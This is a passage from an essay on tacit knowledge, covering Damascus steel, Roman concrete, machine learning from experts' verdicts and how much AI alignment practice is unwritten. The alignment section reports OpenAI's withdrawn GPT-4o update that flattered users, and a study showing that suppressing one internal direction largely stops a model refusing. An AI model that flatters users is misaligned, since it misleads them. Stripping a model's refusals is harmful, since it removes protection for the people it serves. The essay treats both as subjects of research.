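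2,300 g × 0.00004 ≈ 0.09 g.

Molybdenum works about as well, and chromium, niobium and manganese also have some effect.

Verhoeven and colleagues think the process works as follows.

1. As the molten steel solidifies, the trace elements collect in the gaps between the growing crystals.
2. The smith's hammering flattens these regions into thin sheets that run along the blade.
3. The smith has to reheat the blade again and again, and each time the smaller carbide particles dissolve. Those in the sheets seem to stay larger than their neighbours and gradually crowd them out.
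4. Bands begin to appear after a few rounds of heating and cooling, and become clear after six to eight.

They admitted in 1998 that they had not settled how the third step works. Their later review, *Damascus Steel Revisited*, reports further experiments supporting the idea that the trace elements collect as the ingot solidifies.

They analysed seven blades more than two centuries old to find out whether the smiths had used such steel. Six contained between 40 and 270 parts per million of vanadium. The seventh had less than 10, but it had 500 parts per million of manganese, and in their experiments 200 parts per million of manganese had been enough to produce bands. All seven therefore fit the theory, although the theory is easier to satisfy because any of several elements can produce the bands.

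The old blades also contained a lot of phosphorus, which makes steel crack when a smith hammers it hot. This is why Parisian smiths in the nineteenth century could not forge Indian ingots. Verhoeven and Pendray solved this by packing the ingot in iron oxide and baking it for ten to twelve hours, until it had a skin of soft, nearly pure iron that held it together. Pendray later obtained a partly forged bar from an old Indian armoury and found that it had been treated the same way, so the modern method probably matches the old one for at least this step.

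Some swords have a ladder pattern across the blade, which smiths made by putting grooves in a nearly finished blade and then hammering it flat. Verhoeven and Pendray tried both cutting the grooves and pressing them in with a die. The results looked almost identical, so nobody can tell from a finished sword which method its maker used.

### Did the ore run out?

Verhoeven and colleagues used the vanadium to explain why smiths stopped making the blades. A master could teach an apprentice to treat, forge and grind an ingot until the pattern appeared, but not to choose ingots with the right trace elements, because they looked just like the others. If the Indian ingots had for generations come from an ore that happened to contain vanadium, and that ore then ran out or became inaccessible, smiths following the same steps would have got plain blades. They would have had no reason to teach the method,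 and their other skills would have died with them, so a later supply of good ore would not have revived the craft.

This is plausible, but little direct evidence supports it. Verhoeven and his co-authors noted that they had no data on trace elements in the Indian ores, which would be the obvious way to test it. Seven blades can show what successful ingots contained, but not whether the supply changed around 1750. Guns were also replacing swords, and falling demand could have ended the craft without any change in the ore. In either case, secrecy made the craft more fragile, because the method could be lost if the few masters who knew it died.

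The story also fits awkwardly with another of their conclusions. They found it much easier to make a plain blade than a patterned one, and inferred that smiths had probably turned only a small fraction of Indian steel into good patterned blades. Smiths who often failed may have noticed that ingots from some places or merchants worked better than others. Some historians think the good ingots all came from southern India, apparently from around Hyderabad. A smith could have learned where the good ingots came from, and told others, without having heard of vanadium.

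Smiths today don't depend on any particular ore. Leaving out the phosphorus removes the cracking problem, and Verhoeven and Pendray found that the blades still came out very well. Knife Steel Nerds' *Damascus, Steel and Knife Properties* describes how the smith Spencer Sandison melts high-purity iron with pig iron and adds a little niobium instead of vanadium. He gets the niobium from a supplier who can tell him its composition.

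### Roman concrete and the order of mixing

A written recipe for Roman concrete survived. Around 25 BCE, Vitruvius told builders in *On Architecture* to burn white stone in a kiln to make lime, slake it, and mix one part lime with three parts pit sand or two parts river or sea sand. He also praised a powder from the country around Vesuvius, which we now know to be volcanic ash. Builders packed stones or broken brick into this mortar to make concrete. *Sustainable Mortars for Application in the Cultural Heritage Field* reports that the Romans' high-strength mortar lasted until the Middle Ages.

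Vitruvius explained the hardening of lime by the balance of air, water, earth and fire in the stone. Lancaster (2021), in *Mortars and plasters*, observes that ancient authors did not understand the chemistry but knew which ingredients performed well. They also had practical tests. Vitruvius wrote that good pit sand crackles when rubbed in the palm and leaves no dirt on a white cloth. However, scribes introduced errors into his text, and its technical Latin is often ambiguous. In 1450 the architect Leon Battista Alberti complained that Vitruvius might as well never have written it.

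The present dispute is over the word "slake". Burning limestone produces quicklime, calcium oxide, which reacts with water to give slaked lime:

CaO + H₂O → Ca(OH)₂ + heat.

Most readers have taken Vitruvius to mean that builders slaked the lime before mixing it with sand or ash. In hot mixing, they would instead stir dry quicklime into the ash and then add water, so the lime slaked inside the mortar and heated it.

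Seymour, Maragh and colleagues (2023), in *Hot mixing*, proposed that the Romans had mixed quicklime into their mortar, after studying samples from the city wall of Privernum, near Rome. Like most Roman mortar, it contains small white lumps of lime, which earlier researchers had attributed to poor burning or insufficient mixing, among other things. Minerals in the lumps suggested that they had hardened with little water present, which could have happened if the heat of quicklime reacting with water had dried out the mortar. Similar lumps formed when the team mixed quicklime into modern concrete.

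They also thought the lumps might help the concrete last. Water entering a crack would dissolve some of the calcium and redeposit it as the mineral calcite until the crack closed. To test this, they split concrete cylinders, left a half-millimetre gap and ran water through it. In samples made with quicklime, calcite filled the gap and the flow stopped within thirty days, while the sample without quicklime kept leaking. But the main binder in these samples was modern Portland cement, so the experiment shows that cracks can close this way but doesn't establish that this kept Roman walls standing.

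Seymour and colleagues tried to reconcile hot mixing with Vitruvius's text by pointing to his choice of words. He used *macerata* for the lime in plaster and *extincta* for the lime in structural mortar, and they suggested that *extincta* might mean lime slaked along with the other ingredients. Lancaster, who had surveyed the ancient texts two years earlier, took both words to mean only that the lime had been slaked. Her reading seems more natural, because Vitruvius puts the slaking before the mixing. In another passage, he explains why the volcanic powder works by saying that materials which fire has left warm and dry give off heat when suddenly soaked and quickly form a solid mass, but he is not giving mixing instructions there.

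Better evidence came from a house in Pompeii that builders were renovating when Vesuvius erupted in 79 CE. *An unfinished Pompeian construction site reveals ancient Roman building technology* (Vaserman, Weaver and colleagues, 2025) describes stacked roof tiles, plumb bobs, an axe and a half-built wall. One room held a large pile of dry-mixed volcanic material and lime, with a shovel mark still in it. The pile's composition closely matched the new wall's.

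Quicklime slaked with only a little water also turns into a dry powder, which builders could have mixed with ash, so a dry pile alone does not prove hot mixing. Vaserman and colleagues therefore compared the lime with one modern sample each of quicklime and slaked lime. Both kinds absorb carbon dioxide, but quicklime that does so quickly and with little water takes up more of the lighter forms of carbon and oxygen. The pile and the new wall resembled the quicklime, while a mortar used for repairs was closer to the slaked lime. Several broken jars on the site also held lime. The builders appear to have mixed their structural mortar hot and kept slaked lime for repairs and finishing. This is strong evidence for one house, though more modern samples would make it stronger.

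Admir Masic, who worked on both studies, suggests in Archaeology's *Roman Concrete Ingredients at Pompeii Analyzed* that Vitruvius may still have described his own time correctly, since he wrote about a century before the eruption. Nobody yet knows how common hot mixing was, according to The Conversation's *A 2,000-year-old building site reveals the raw ingredients for ancient Roman concrete* (2025).

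Zhu, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Mineralized carbonates contribute to the millennial durability of Roman concrete*, found similar lumps in a second-century latrine at Hadrian's Villa, but no direct evidence of deliberate hot mixing. They thought that incomplete burning, partial slaking and centuries of exposure to carbon dioxide could explain the lumps. They also could not tell whether the lime was originally quicklime or slaked lime, because all of it had turned to calcite. These findings are not evidence against hot mixing at Pompeii, but they make it riskier to infer hot mixing from lumps alone, which was a large part of the argument at Privernum.

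Zhu and colleagues also warn against concluding that Roman concrete is generally more durable than ours. Modern concrete mostly deteriorates because the steel bars inside it rust, and Roman concrete had none. We also see only the Roman structures that survived.

### What was missing and how people replaced it

| Technology | What was missing | What survived | How people recovered it |
|---|---|---|---|
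| F-1 engine | Demand, then production tools, seals and most of the experienced staff | Drawings, whole engines and a few veterans | Engineers dismantled and scanned an engine, fired one component and designed a simpler engine |
| Wootz steel | The smiths' methods and perhaps a supply of suitable ore | Swords, a few unfinished bars and plain descriptions of the method | A bladesmith and a metallurgist made many trial blades and compared them with old ones |
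| Roman concrete | The builders' working practice, including perhaps the order of mixing | Buildings, Vitruvius's recipe and one interrupted building site | Chemists analysed old mortar and tested new mixtures |

The wootz smiths probably depended on something they did not know about, as the makers of Fogbank later did. If so, no smith could have written down that the steel needed vanadium. Verhoeven and Pendray began in much the same position, since their own ingots formed patterns because of an impurity they had not chosen. They could get further because they had instruments to detect the impurity and a theory of how steel solidifies to explain its effect.

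Roman builders may have been in a similar position with hot mixing. They could see that hot-mixed mortar tended to set quickly and that a dry mix was convenient to store, but they could hardly have observed calcite filling cracks over centuries. If that process did help the walls last, the builders chose the method for other reasons and got the durability by accident.

Makers can still leave useful clues about things they do not understand. Vitruvius did not know why volcanic ash improved mortar, but he wrote down where to get it, and a builder who followed his directions would have had the right chemistry. Similarly, a smith who recorded which merchant supplied his best cakes would have helped others get steel containing vanadium, for as long as the merchant's source lasted. Samples last longer than directions, and chemists could measure the trace elements in old swords centuries later,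 although the smiths had not intended the swords as records. A laboratory that wants its successors to repeat its work could therefore keep samples and note its suppliers, even where nobody can see why they would matter.

In all three cases, people changed the old process rather than simply restoring it. The F-1B's designers replaced the welds, Sandison replaced the vanadium, and, according to the American Ceramic Society, the team behind the hot-mixing hypothesis is trying to sell a modern concrete inspired by the Roman one. They wanted the engine's thrust, the steel's pattern or the concrete's durability, and chose methods that suited the materials and skills they had. These famous cases may not be typical, but a rebuilder with better tools than the original makers usually has little reason to copy every step.

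Knowing that the thing could be done also helped the rebuilders. Pendray could keep making ingots after hundreds of attempts because the swords in museums proved that somebody had once succeeded. He could also check his results against those swords. Designers of a new engine can likewise check it on a test stand. People who use a new method need some such test because they can no longer argue that the product must work because it was made the old way. Nobody could fully test the new Fogbank like this. The durability of Roman concrete is also hard to test, since a crack that closes in thirty days is little evidence of how a wall will look in two thousand years.

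## Polanyi's paradox and what machine learning captures

A programmer may be unable to write a program that does a skilled person's job, even though that person can usually be asked how to do it. In *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014), the economist David Autor used this difficulty to explain which jobs computers had changed. A conventional program is a list of rules that somebody has to state. People can state the rules of bookkeeping and of much repetitive factory work, and machines took over a good deal of both. Nobody can fully state the rules for cracking an egg on the edge of a bowl or writing a persuasive paragraph. Autor argued that such tasks had resisted automation, and that this helped explain why low-paid and high-paid jobs had grown while those in the middle shrank.

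Autor described two ways around the paradox. Engineers can simplify the surroundings until stated rules are enough, or they can use machine learning to infer a rule from examples. In 2014, he found the results of machine learning uneven. He reported that computer scientists disagreed about whether more data and computing power would help, or whether the systems would be right on average but miss the most important exceptions.

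### Fitting a rule to an expert's verdicts

Suppose engineers want a program to make the same judgments as the lime-kiln operator who never explained what sounded wrong. They record the kiln several times, measure the loudness of its low rumble (r) and its high hiss (h), and note his verdict each time. They then use a perceptron, one of the oldest learning methods. It calculates a score,

s = ar + bh + c,

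and classifies the kiln as faulty if the score is above zero. The numbers a, b and c start at zero, and the program changes them only when it disagrees with the operator. If he said "faulty", it adds r to a, h to b and 1 to c. If he said "fine", it subtracts the same amounts.

| Recording | r | h | Operator's verdict | Score | Program's verdict | a, b, c afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
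| 1 | 1 | 3 | faulty | 0 | fine | 1, 3, 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | fine | 7 | faulty | −2, 2, 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | faulty | 2 | faulty | −2, 2, 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | fine | −2 | fine | −2, 2, 0 |

After two corrections, the program's classifications match the operator's on all four recordings. Its score is now 2h − 2r, so it labels the kiln faulty whenever the hiss is louder than the rumble. Nobody stated that rule, and the operator may not know that he follows it.

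The operator may not follow this rule, either. The four recordings also fit a simpler rule, that the kiln is faulty whenever h is above 2. The two rules give different verdicts on a recording with r = 5 and h = 4, much as Wittgenstein's pupil and his teacher disagreed about how to continue after 1000. More recordings would narrow the choice of rules. The program also learns to predict the operator's verdicts, not the state of the kiln, so it will repeat his mistakes.

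A program can learn from an expert only if somebody has recorded a trace of what the expert responds to. If the operator also watches the colour of the smoke, he may give different verdicts on two recordings that both have r = 2 and h = 2, and no values of a, b and c could then reproduce both. A model trained on circuit diagrams of the TEA laser could not have copied the habit of keeping the lead short, because the diagrams don't show its length. It might have worked out from physics that the lead must be short, but it would then have rediscovered this rather than learned it from the expert.

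A computer may not need an expert's examples if it can score the outcome. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, using the results of the games as feedback instead of a teacher's judgments.

### What support agents picked up

Customer support leaves unusually full records because agents who work by chat type everything they tell the customer. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) examines 5,172 agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered American small businesses' questions about software. The software company had introduced an assistant based on GPT-3, an early large language model with 175 billion adjustable numbers, compared with three in the kiln program. The assistant's developers had trained it further on past conversations labelled by outcome, giving extra weight to those of the best agents. It suggested replies and linked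 to the company's technical documents, and agents could ignore both.

The company gave agents access at different times, mostly in the autumn of 2020 and the following winter, and 1,636 of them eventually used the assistant. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared agents before and after they received it, using colleagues without it to allow for other changes:

yᵢₜ = αᵢ + δₜ + βAIᵢₜ + γXᵢₜ + εᵢₜ

Here y is the number of problems that agent i resolved per hour in month t, α is the agent's usual level, δ is anything that affected all agents that month, X is the agent's time in the job and ε is whatever is left over. AI is 1 once the agent has the assistant and 0 before, so β is the gain from having it. The gain was 0.30 problems an hour on a base of 1.97, or 15 per cent.

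Less skilled and less experienced agents gained about 30 per cent. Agents with two months' experience and the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience and no assistant. The best agents gained little, and the quality of their conversations fell slightly. This is roughly what one would expect if the assistant was passing on the best agents' habits, since those agents already had them.

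The agents seem to have learned from the assistant as well as pasting in its suggestions. When it broke down, agents who had used it for a few months still finished chats faster than they had before they got it, especially if they had followed its suggestions closely. Less skilled agents also began to write more like skilled ones. On a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, the similarity between the two groups' messages rose from 0.55 to 0.61.

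Managers chose who got the assistant first, which could have inflated the measured gain. But an estimate based on when each team, rather than each agent, first received it found an even larger gain. It is harder to tell how much of the gain came from tacit knowledge, because the assistant also supplied explicit knowledge through links to documents and improved the agents' English through its suggested replies. Breakdowns were rare, so the evidence from them is noisy, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues call the comparison of messages only suggestive. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, also interprets their results as consistent with the spread of good agents' practices. Its own evidence suggests that AI can disrupt the work of top performers.

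The assistant made no suggestions on topics where it had too little training data. It shortened chats most on moderately rare problems, by about 14 per cent, compared with 10 per cent on the most common problems and 11 per cent on the rarest. Agents already knew how to handle common problems such as resetting a password, and the assistant had probably been trained on few examples of the rarest ones.

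The supply of examples could also shrink. The best agents accepted more suggestions over time, even though this did not improve their work. If they stop inventing their own replies, later versions of the assistant will have fewer new solutions to learn from. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no such decline, but they studied only a short period.

On average, agents followed only 38 per cent of the suggestions. Some of the suggestions they ignored were probably wrong or irrelevant, so agents now had to judge the assistant's advice as part of their job. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026) describes the skills needed to work with AI as tacit, unevenly distributed and rarely taught. The skills that buyers of laboratory machines needed had changed in a similar way.

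### Learning what people could simply say

Once learning from examples worked, engineers began to use it even where they already had the rules. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati called this "Polanyi's revenge" in a 2021 article in Communications of the ACM. He complained about researchers who trained a system on billions of examples to solve Rubik's Cube, although the puzzle's rules are simple. He had also heard of companies that turned their written procedures into data so that a system could learn the procedures from the data. He compared such a system to a new employee who refuses to be told the procedures and insists on learning them by watching.

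Kambhampati worried mainly about safety, and less about wasted effort. People can inspect and dispute a stated rule more easily than one spread across a network's numbers. A system may also learn something nobody meant to teach it. He cited a commercial melanoma-detection program that was easily misled by surgical markings beside harmless moles. A dermatologist could tell a trainee to ignore the ink, but a program that learns only from labelled pictures cannot use such an instruction.

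This complaint is somewhat weaker than it was in 2021. People can now give a language model a rule in plain words, or have it write a conventional program that applies the rule. But the model's ability to follow instructions also comes from training on examples, and nobody can guarantee how it will apply a rule in an unusual case. Ryle's chess pupil similarly could recite maxims perfectly but had trouble applying them. Kambhampati's point about inspection still holds, because a user can read the instruction but not the process that applies it.

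### Whether a model can join a community

Language models are a difficult case for Collins's view that machines lack collective tacit knowledge. In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, Collins (2024) concedes that they come closer to human socialisation than any earlier kind of AI. They learn from language that communities keep changing, whereas older programs depended on fixed rules extracted from experts.

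Collins objects that language models learn from the internet and not from a society. A child first learns to speak among a few people who describe the world consistently, and Collins speculates that this is how she acquires a sense of truth. In his scheme, a language model skips this stage, starting partway through secondary school and reading everything at once, including text by cranks and liars. Developers then have people rank the model's answers and train it towards the preferred ones, which Collins calls retrospective socialisation. This common alignment method resembles training a program on the kiln operator's verdicts, and it carries the same risk that the program will learn the judges' mistakes.

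Collins accepts that machines able to understand speech and recognise objects might one day have something like a child's upbringing. A referee thought his paper was already outdated, because the version of ChatGPT Collins tried had invented book titles and a newer version had not. Collins replied that fixing one example did not show that anyone had removed the cause. If someone had, he wanted to know how, because that would teach people something about socialisation.

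*Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) applies the argument to research. It argues that new science begins as talk within small groups of experts, and that only some of this talk reaches print. Its main example is a paper by a physics professor that Collins sent to several gravitational wave physicists. The paper looked professional, but the physicists recognised it as fringe science and decided not to study it. They had never heard of the journal or the author, the citations were incestuous, and the style was subtly wrong.

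Several of these clues leave written traces that a model could learn from. Collins and Thorne accept that a model might happen to learn similar criteria, but they argue that physicists would not want to rely on statistics that rule out every new idea. Experts sometimes consider a wild claim because they respect the person who makes it. Models learn little about this respect if people express it mainly in conversation.

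Collins learned a good deal of gravitational wave physics by spending 45 years among the physicists, and he and Thorne can imagine placing a language model in such a group. They think it would still lack a general apprenticeship in physics, and they worry that developers could not control what models learned from so much uncontrolled speech. But if a model did learn a group's judgments from transcripts of its meetings, some of what Collins classes as collective knowledge would turn out to be relational, meaning it was unwritten only because nobody had recorded the meetings.

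Collins and Thorne also tested models with a variation on the Monty Hall problem. In the original, a game-show host hides a car in one of three boxes and goats in the other two. The contestant picks box A, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens box C to reveal a goat. Switching to box B then wins the car two times in three. In the new version, the players are survivors of an apocalypse. In April 2025, all 20 models tested recommended switching to B. The ten people whose answers Collins and Thorne counted all considered that a survivor might prefer a goat, in which case keeping A is the better choice.

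The comparison was not quite fair to the models. Collins and Thorne had first explained the original puzzle and its solution to the human respondents, so the apocalypse stood out as the only new element. The researchers also left out four human replies, including a bare "yes" that might have matched the models' advice.

Collins and Thorne predict that models will soon pass the test because people will have written about it, not because the models reason better. They explain an earlier case the same way. In 2023 ChatGPT recommended changing boxes even when the doors were made of glass and the contestant could see the car, but later versions got this right. Collins then made up a version in which the goats defecated on their way into the boxes, and ChatGPT handled that too. He and Thorne admit that its success "remains a puzzle". It is hard to see how earlier discussion of glass doors would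 have been enough.

The systems of late 2026 do not fit Collins and Thorne's broadest claim, that language models fail whenever a question is too new for anyone to have discussed it in writing. AI systems have proved theorems that mathematicians had tried to prove for decades, and no text contained those proofs. Collins and Thorne make an exception for "hypernormal" fields, where researchers agree so completely on methods that progress consists of solving set puzzles. Mathematics might qualify, since anyone with the training can check a proof. But they describe work in such fields as limited by time and resources, not by a need for creativity, and that description fits poorly with problems that generations of able people had failed to solve.

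Collins's argument is stronger for judgments that nobody can check so directly, such as which odd result deserves a month's work. Reilly and colleagues' AI agents had trouble choosing a laboratory's next step, which fits the view that models lack part of what scientists learn from one another. But the agents may just have needed more training on such decisions, and laboratories could supply the data by keeping records of them.

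### Copying a skill without reading it

People can usually both read and copy explicit knowledge, but they can usually copy a trained model without being able to read it. Its weights, the numbers that training has adjusted, are a file that anyone with access can copy exactly and run on suitable computers without meeting its developers. A person who opens the file sees only numbers, usually too many to understand, although the kiln program has just three. In Collins's terms, the developers have made the skill explicit by building a machine that performs it, though not by explaining it scientifically.

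Exact copies protect a skill from some of the losses that Lockheed suffered, which occur when people retire or get out of practice, but not from changes in the world. If the kiln's owners install a new burner, the old program may keep giving verdicts with high confidence that are now wrong. Engineers who cannot read the rule will not know which part of it to change. Unlike someone trying to learn from a human expert, though, they can test the model thousands of times while varying one thing at a time.

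Philosophers disagree about whether a model has tacit knowledge. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, starts from an account by the philosopher Martin Davies. He treats tacit knowledge of a rule as an inner structure that produces the behaviour the rule describes. In an example from the philosopher Gareth Evans, a small language has ten names and ten predicates, which combine into 100 sentences. One speaker has memorised the meaning of each sentence separately. Another has learned the 20 words and how to combine them. Both understand every sentence, but if the second speaker forgot one name, she would lose ten sentences at once. On Davies's account, only she tacitly knows the rules for the separate words.

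Davies denied that neural networks could acquire tacit knowledge in this sense, but Budding argues that certain features of language models' architecture meet his conditions. If she is right, researchers may be able to find and alter the part of a model responsible for a particular rule. Her conclusion concerns a model's internal workings, whereas sociologists ask whether people have put the knowledge into words. A model could therefore have tacit knowledge, in Davies's sense, of a rule that textbooks state.

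Researchers have transferred some knowledge from a model back to people. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked inside AlphaZero for chess concepts that went beyond what human players knew. They taught these concepts to four top grandmasters using positions that illustrated them. All four became better at solving such positions. With only four players, it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the concepts and how much from practice with an unfamiliar kind of problem.

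The grandmasters learned from examples, so a skill can pass from a machine to a person without anyone putting it into words. This required players who were already among the best in the world. A beginner shown the same positions would probably have learned very little from them.

Language models might also help people put tacit knowledge into words. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, suggests using them to turn implicit ideas into explicit language. Engineers could give a model the kiln recordings and the operator's verdicts and ask it to propose a rule in words. A newcomer could use the rule even if it didn't describe how the operator really decides. The engineers could check it by comparing the newcomer's verdicts with the operator's on recordings new to both the newcomer and the model.

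## How much of AI alignment practice is unwritten

Anyone who has a trained model's file can copy the model, but the file doesn't show how to make the next model behave well. The people who did the training have put part of that know-how into papers, code and published principles, but nobody has measured how much they have left out. The most useful evidence comes from outsiders' attempts to repeat published work, and from tests of whether experienced researchers agree about which work is worth doing.

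### From text predictor to assistant

Developers start with a base model trained only to predict text. It can continue almost any document, including a cruel or dishonest one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, an international report, divides the development of trustworthy systems into defining the system's purpose, building it, and verifying that it works as specified. Alignment work involves all three, though developers go back and forth between them.

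Some AI companies write down what they want their training to achieve. Anthropic publishes a constitution for its model Claude, and OpenAI publishes a Model Spec. Each company has to decide how much to settle by rule. Anthropic's constitution mostly relies on the model's judgment, so somebody at the company still has to recognise good judgment in a particular answer.

Developers then collect example conversations and train the model to imitate them. They choose which requests to include and in what proportions, and decide when an example is good enough to keep. Next they ask people to compare pairs of answers, and train a second model, called a reward model, to give each answer a score r that fits the choices:

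P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

Equal scores mean an even chance that people prefer A, and a lead of one point means a 73 per cent chance. The developers use these scores in reinforcement learning, which adjusts the assistant towards answers that earn more, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier self. For a prompt x and an answer y, they try to increase the average of

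r(x, y) − β ln[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)].

Here π is the probability that the model now gives that answer, π₀ is the probability before this stage, and β sets how heavily the model is penalized for departing from its earlier behavior. If β is too low, the model may find answers that score well but that people dislike, and if it is too high, the model hardly changes. No formula gives the right value, so developers try several and read the outputs. In constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model makes many of the comparisons by applying written principles. People judge fewer pairs, but they still have to write the principles and decide whether the results are acceptable.

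Behavioural tests also need interpretation. A test program has to find the answer in the model's output. The RLHF Book lecture *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* mentions that this step has produced formatting bugs, which became more complicated once models worked as agents. A newcomer may believe a low score that might lead an experienced tester to suspect a bug.

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) compared a model's average internal activity on harmful and harmless requests. Suppressing the difference largely stopped the model from refusing. The subtraction is simple, but researchers have to choose the requests, decide where in the network to look, and judge whether the result explains the behaviour or only accompanies it.

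### Few trained hands, many unwritten answers

Little of this know-how is somatic. The work requires no manual dexterity, though someone who has read thousands of transcripts may spot an odd one before she can explain what is wrong with it, much as expert chick sexers can tell a chick's sex without being able to say how.

Much more of it is relational. Companies keep their training data and recipes secret, and people hurrying to release a model don't write up every setting. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes one of the best-documented early projects. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write and compare answers, gave them detailed instructions, and answered their questions in a shared chat room. The paper includes the instructions but leaves out the chat, which OpenAI could have published, so whatever the contractors learned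 there was unwritten only for outsiders.

The sense of what counts as a good answer is at least partly collective. Those contractors agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time, and a second group, whose choices OpenAI had not used for training, did so about 77 per cent of the time. Both rates are well above chance, but the agreement can't all come from a shared culture, because both groups had read instructions.

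People also need a sense of which results are worrying. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users and encouraged bad ideas, and withdrew it within days. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), the company said that test scores and a trial with a small number of users had looked good, but some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway and later called this the wrong decision. This is a single case, and people tend to remember the warnings that came true. But the testers had noticed something that the company's release tests did not measure. Once developers knew what to look for, they could write tests for it, so at least this part of the testers' judgment did not have to stay tacit.

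### Settings that nobody mentioned

Reinforcement learning research shows how much a paper can leave out even when its writers have nothing to hide. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning That Matters* (2018), Henderson and colleagues ran one algorithm ten times on a simulated running task, changing only the random numbers the program started from. When they split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group, the two averages looked like the results of different algorithms. They also found that different programmers' versions of the same published algorithm could perform very differently.

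PPO, an OpenAI algorithm that developers later used to train language models on human feedback, replaced an older algorithm called TRPO. PPO's creators attributed its improvement to a new way of limiting each update. In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (2020), Engstrom and colleagues identified nine smaller differences in the code, such as how it scaled rewards and set the network's starting values. By adding such details to TRPO and removing them from PPO, they found that the details accounted for most of PPO's advantage. Like the builders of the TEA laser, PPO's creators had a method that worked but were partly wrong about why.

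The same thing happened in alignment itself. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), Huang and colleagues tried to reproduce OpenAI's 2020 work on training models to write summaries that people prefer, and listed more than 20 details that mattered. For example, if a program uses the same invisible marker for blank padding and for the end of a summary, and makes the model ignore padding during training, the model never learns to stop. Huang and colleagues got the method to work with the help of data and models that OpenAI had released, and anyone can now read their list. These details were all relational tacit knowledge, and most were probably of the unnoticed kind.

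Edward Raff tried to reimplement 255 machine-learning papers without using their authors' code. *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (2019) reports that he succeeded with about 64 per cent. When he emailed authors for help, he succeeded with about 85 per cent of the papers whose authors replied and 4 per cent of those whose authors did not. Authors who reply may also write clearer papers, so their answers may not explain the whole gap. Still, Raff got this help by email, which suggests that much of what he lacked could be written in a few sentences.

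AI agents have since taken the same kind of test. For *PaperBench* (2025), Starace and colleagues at OpenAI asked agents to reproduce 20 recent papers from scratch, with a page of clarifications for each. The papers' authors helped write the marking scheme. The best agent earned 21 per cent of the marks. Even with the clarifications, people with or studying for doctorates in machine learning earned only 41 per cent on three of the papers after 48 hours, counting their best attempts, against 27 per cent for OpenAI's o1. These models are now old, and their scores are weak evidence of what agents can do today.

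Agents do much better when they have the code. CORE-Bench asks them to install a published study's software, run it and report the results. In December 2025 one of its creators, Sayash Kapoor, declared it solved after Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 95 per cent. The score is higher than those on PaperBench partly because the model was newer and because running a program is easier than writing one. An agent can also run a program successfully without it or anyone else knowing which of the program's settings mattered.

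### A laser test for alignment methods

Companies routinely give their assistants character traits, such as curiosity or frankness, but Maiya and colleagues complained in *Open Character Training* (2025) that academics had hardly studied how this is done. They published the first open version of the process, with code. They wrote short constitutions for 11 characters, including a humorous one and a malevolent one, and trained three freely available models on comparisons and on the models' own reflections about themselves. The trained characters held up better under hostile prompting than those the team produced with instructions alone.

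This is about as close as anyone has come to the alignment equivalent of building a laser from the literature. It shows that a small team can make a version of an industrial method work on small models. But one member of the team, Evan Hubinger, worked at Anthropic, which trains Claude's character, so the team was not cut off from people with experience. The team also had no original to compare its results with, so it could show that its characters were consistent but not that its method was as good as the one companies use.

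A stricter test could go as follows.

1. A laboratory chooses a method that works on a particular base model. Before anyone starts, it fixes the tests that will count as success, and keeps some of them private.
2. Several capable teams with no ties to the laboratory receive the same base model and the same amount of computing.
3. Some teams get only the paper. Others also get the code and data, and a third group also spends a few weeks with the original staff.
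4. Every team records each question it asks and each answer it gets, so that researchers can later see whether a sentence was enough or the team needed practice.
5. The successful teams then apply the method to a different base model, where they can't just reuse the old settings.

The last step matters because a team could pass the other steps by running the laboratory's program. AI agents could replace some of the teams, since the same agent can start afresh many times, each time with different documents. The laboratory's own model would be a poor choice because it may have learned the staff's habits in training.

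### Ten researchers and 92 pairs of proposals

People who train alignment researchers put most weight on research taste, the judgment of which problems, experiments and results are worth pursuing or trusting. *TastyBench* (2025), an attempt to measure it in language models, describes it as "the set of intuitions and good judgment" that guides researchers when there is no obvious way to find the right answer. It distinguishes strategic taste, which is choosing what to work on, from tactical taste, which is choosing how to do the work.

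Guides for new researchers mostly recommend relying on someone else's research taste for a while. Chris Olah, a pioneer in the study of neural networks' internals, suggests writing a list of ideas and asking a mentor to rate each one from one to ten. Neel Nanda, who works in the same field, advises people to predict what their mentor will say before they ask. Fellowships such as MATS pair newcomers with experienced researchers, and in Anthropic's four-month programme, full-time researchers pitch projects for the fellows to work on. These arrangements show that researchers believe people learn taste through contact with experienced researchers, but they don't show that this belief is correct.

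Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested how far safety researchers share the same taste in research. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 research proposals and asked ten researchers with six months' to four years' experience to score them. Four researchers read each proposal alone, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores. Before discussion, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched that of someone outside their pair 53 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. Discussion alone did not raise agreement. It rose to 68 per cent only for preferences that researchers had discussed and felt strongly confident about.

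Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and sorted the reasons for disagreement:

| Reason for disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| The researchers expected different results, for example about how well a technique would generalise | 23% |
| They weighed importance, feasibility and novelty differently | 21% |
| One of them misread the proposal | 17% |
| One did not know of relevant earlier work | 9% |
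| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| They were unsure how far a proposal had to answer the question behind it | 5% |
| Other reasons | 19% |

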